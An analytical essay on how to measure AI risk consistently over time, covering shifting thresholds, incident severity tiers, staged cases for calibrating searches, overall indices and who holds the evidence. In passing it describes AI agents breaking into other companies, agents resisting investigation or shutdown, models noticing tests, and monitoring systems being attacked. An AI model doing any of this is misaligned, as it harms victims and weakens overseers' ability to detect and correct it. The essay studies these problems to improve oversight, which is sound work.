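Comparing the danger in 2046 with the danger today will require definitions that stay the same. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for the automation of AI research and the development of new biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic may have had good reasons for these changes, but "below the threshold" no longer means what it meant in the previous report. A chart of how many thresholds Anthropic's models have crossed would therefore mix two standards.

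Severity grades should also rest on something that won't go out of date. METR sorts agent incidents into four tiers by how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers agents that stay within the task's bounds, and the highest covers those that resist an active investigation or shutdown. This scale could apply to any future model, but the finer grading within each tier depends on one Claude model, which its developer may eventually withdraw. A set of cases that people have already graded would let METR check whether each new grader agrees with the last.

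Every count needs a published denominator, such as the number of runs in which an agent could reach the internet, and a description of the search. Companies can measure how well their search works by planting known cases. If staff hide 100 staged break-ins in the logs and the search finds 80, then a count of 40 real ones suggests a true total of about 50. METR did a small version of this when it acted as a stand-in for a misbehaving model. METR's *Updates* lists a similar exercise at OpenAI, where two outside researchers spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses. Staged cases are limited to the kinds of misbehaviour that staff have thought of.

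Methods have to change, and when they do, the old and new ones should run side by side for a while. Suppose that for 2030 an old method counts 100 incidents and a new one counts 250. If the new method counts 300 in 2031, incidents rose by 20 per cent. A reader who saw only the old figure for 2030 and the new one for 2031 would think incidents had tripled. Researchers can also multiply the counts for earlier years by 2.5 to put them on the new scale, provided the old method always missed about the same share of incidents. An overlap of two or three years would test that.

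Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its platform on 19 July 2026 and announced in August that its risk indices had risen severalfold. Scores for the same models on the old version would show how much of this rise came from the models rather than the new version.

The Future of Life Institute's index has a smaller break of the same kind. The institute kept 35 indicators from its previous edition and added two to the current-harms domain, on major safety incidents and military use. xAI failed that domain, where reviewers criticised Grok's sexualised images, and its overall grade fell from D to F. Regrading xAI on the original 35 indicators would show how much of the fall came from its own conduct. One new reviewer also joined the panel, which could have shifted the averages a little.

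### Does one number hide too much?

A company with a serious weakness can still get a respectable average on a combined index. Anthropic's 2.66 includes a B+ for sharing information and a D+ for existential safety, the domain about controlling very powerful systems. Openness about a model's instructions is useful, but it can't make up for the lack of a credible plan to control the model. Letter grades also add noise. The institute's table lists OpenAI's 2.28 as a C, down from C+ in the previous edition, while its text gives the same score as a C+.

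Safety labels can also be misleading. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a "Safety Index" that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. An agent could score well on it and still break into another company during a test. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* called Claude Opus 4.5 the safest frontier model at the time because it had the lowest score on one risk index.

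The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) condenses the evidence further, into weekly probabilities of catastrophe. Several AI models each search the web, read sources and submit a forecast with a short explanation. The question stays fixed, and the explanations help readers see why a figure moved. But the models depend on published information, so if one company searched more widely for incidents, the forecast could rise even though the danger hadn't changed. Such forecasts will also take a long time to check. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) cites experts who put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3 per cent. If none happens by then, forecasts ten times as high will look almost as good.

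An index is still useful for getting attention, and it does little damage if its components appear beside it. Averaging them makes sense only when strength in one compensates for weakness in another.

### Can companies game the measures?

Once a published measure affects a company's reputation or legal duties, the company has a reason to improve its result in the easiest way. Half of the ten information-sharing indicators in the Future of Life Institute's index concern voluntary engagement, such as signing a pledge or answering the institute's survey. Signing a pledge is much easier than building a better monitoring system. The reviewers can allow for this, and one dismissed some companies' commitments as "generic".

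Artificial Analysis builds its index from four public evaluations, whose questions developers can train on, and one of its own, which tests whether models still refuse when users try common tricks. Developers cannot train on private questions like Gray Swan's, but outsiders have to trust the scoring.

Incident counts are the easiest to game, because a company can lower its count by searching less, so readers need to see the search effort beside the count. Comparing several independent records also helps, because a developer might train a model to pass a propensity test but would find it much harder to stop outside researchers and victims from finding traces of break-ins.

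### Who holds the data

Companies control most of the evidence behind all of these efforts. The Future of Life Institute has to assume that official company reports are truthful, and only five of the nine companies answered its survey in 2026. It can't assess some critical practices at all, such as spending on protecting model weights from theft.

Companies can combine more evidence than any outsider. Anthropic's August report sets out its argument as a chain of claims, from "Models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" to the claim that monitoring would probably limit the harm if a model did misbehave. It also lists ways the argument could fail, such as models noticing tests more often than Anthropic believes. But outsiders can read only a redacted version of the report.

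Payment and access also put pressure on evaluators. DeepSeek commissioned and paid for Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). The two agreed in advance on a fee that did not depend on the findings, and DeepSeek had no right to review or veto the findings. METR takes no payment for its assessments but accepts free access to models. These terms are much better than none, but an evaluator that publishes harsh findings might still lose its next commission or its access.

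After the Hugging Face attack, METR asked companies to track such incidents systematically and to let outside experts run the models involved and analyse their training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Two experts quoted by the news site Common Dreams go further and call for a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. They point out that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the attack did so with OpenAI's consent. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* reports that Senator Josh Hawley began his planned inquiry into the attack with a letter asking OpenAI 16 questions.

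Governments could build a better harm series from victims' reports to police and insurers' payout records, without AI companies' consent. Investigators could record on each case whether they had found evidence of AI and how hard they had looked for it, and developers would be unable to edit that record.
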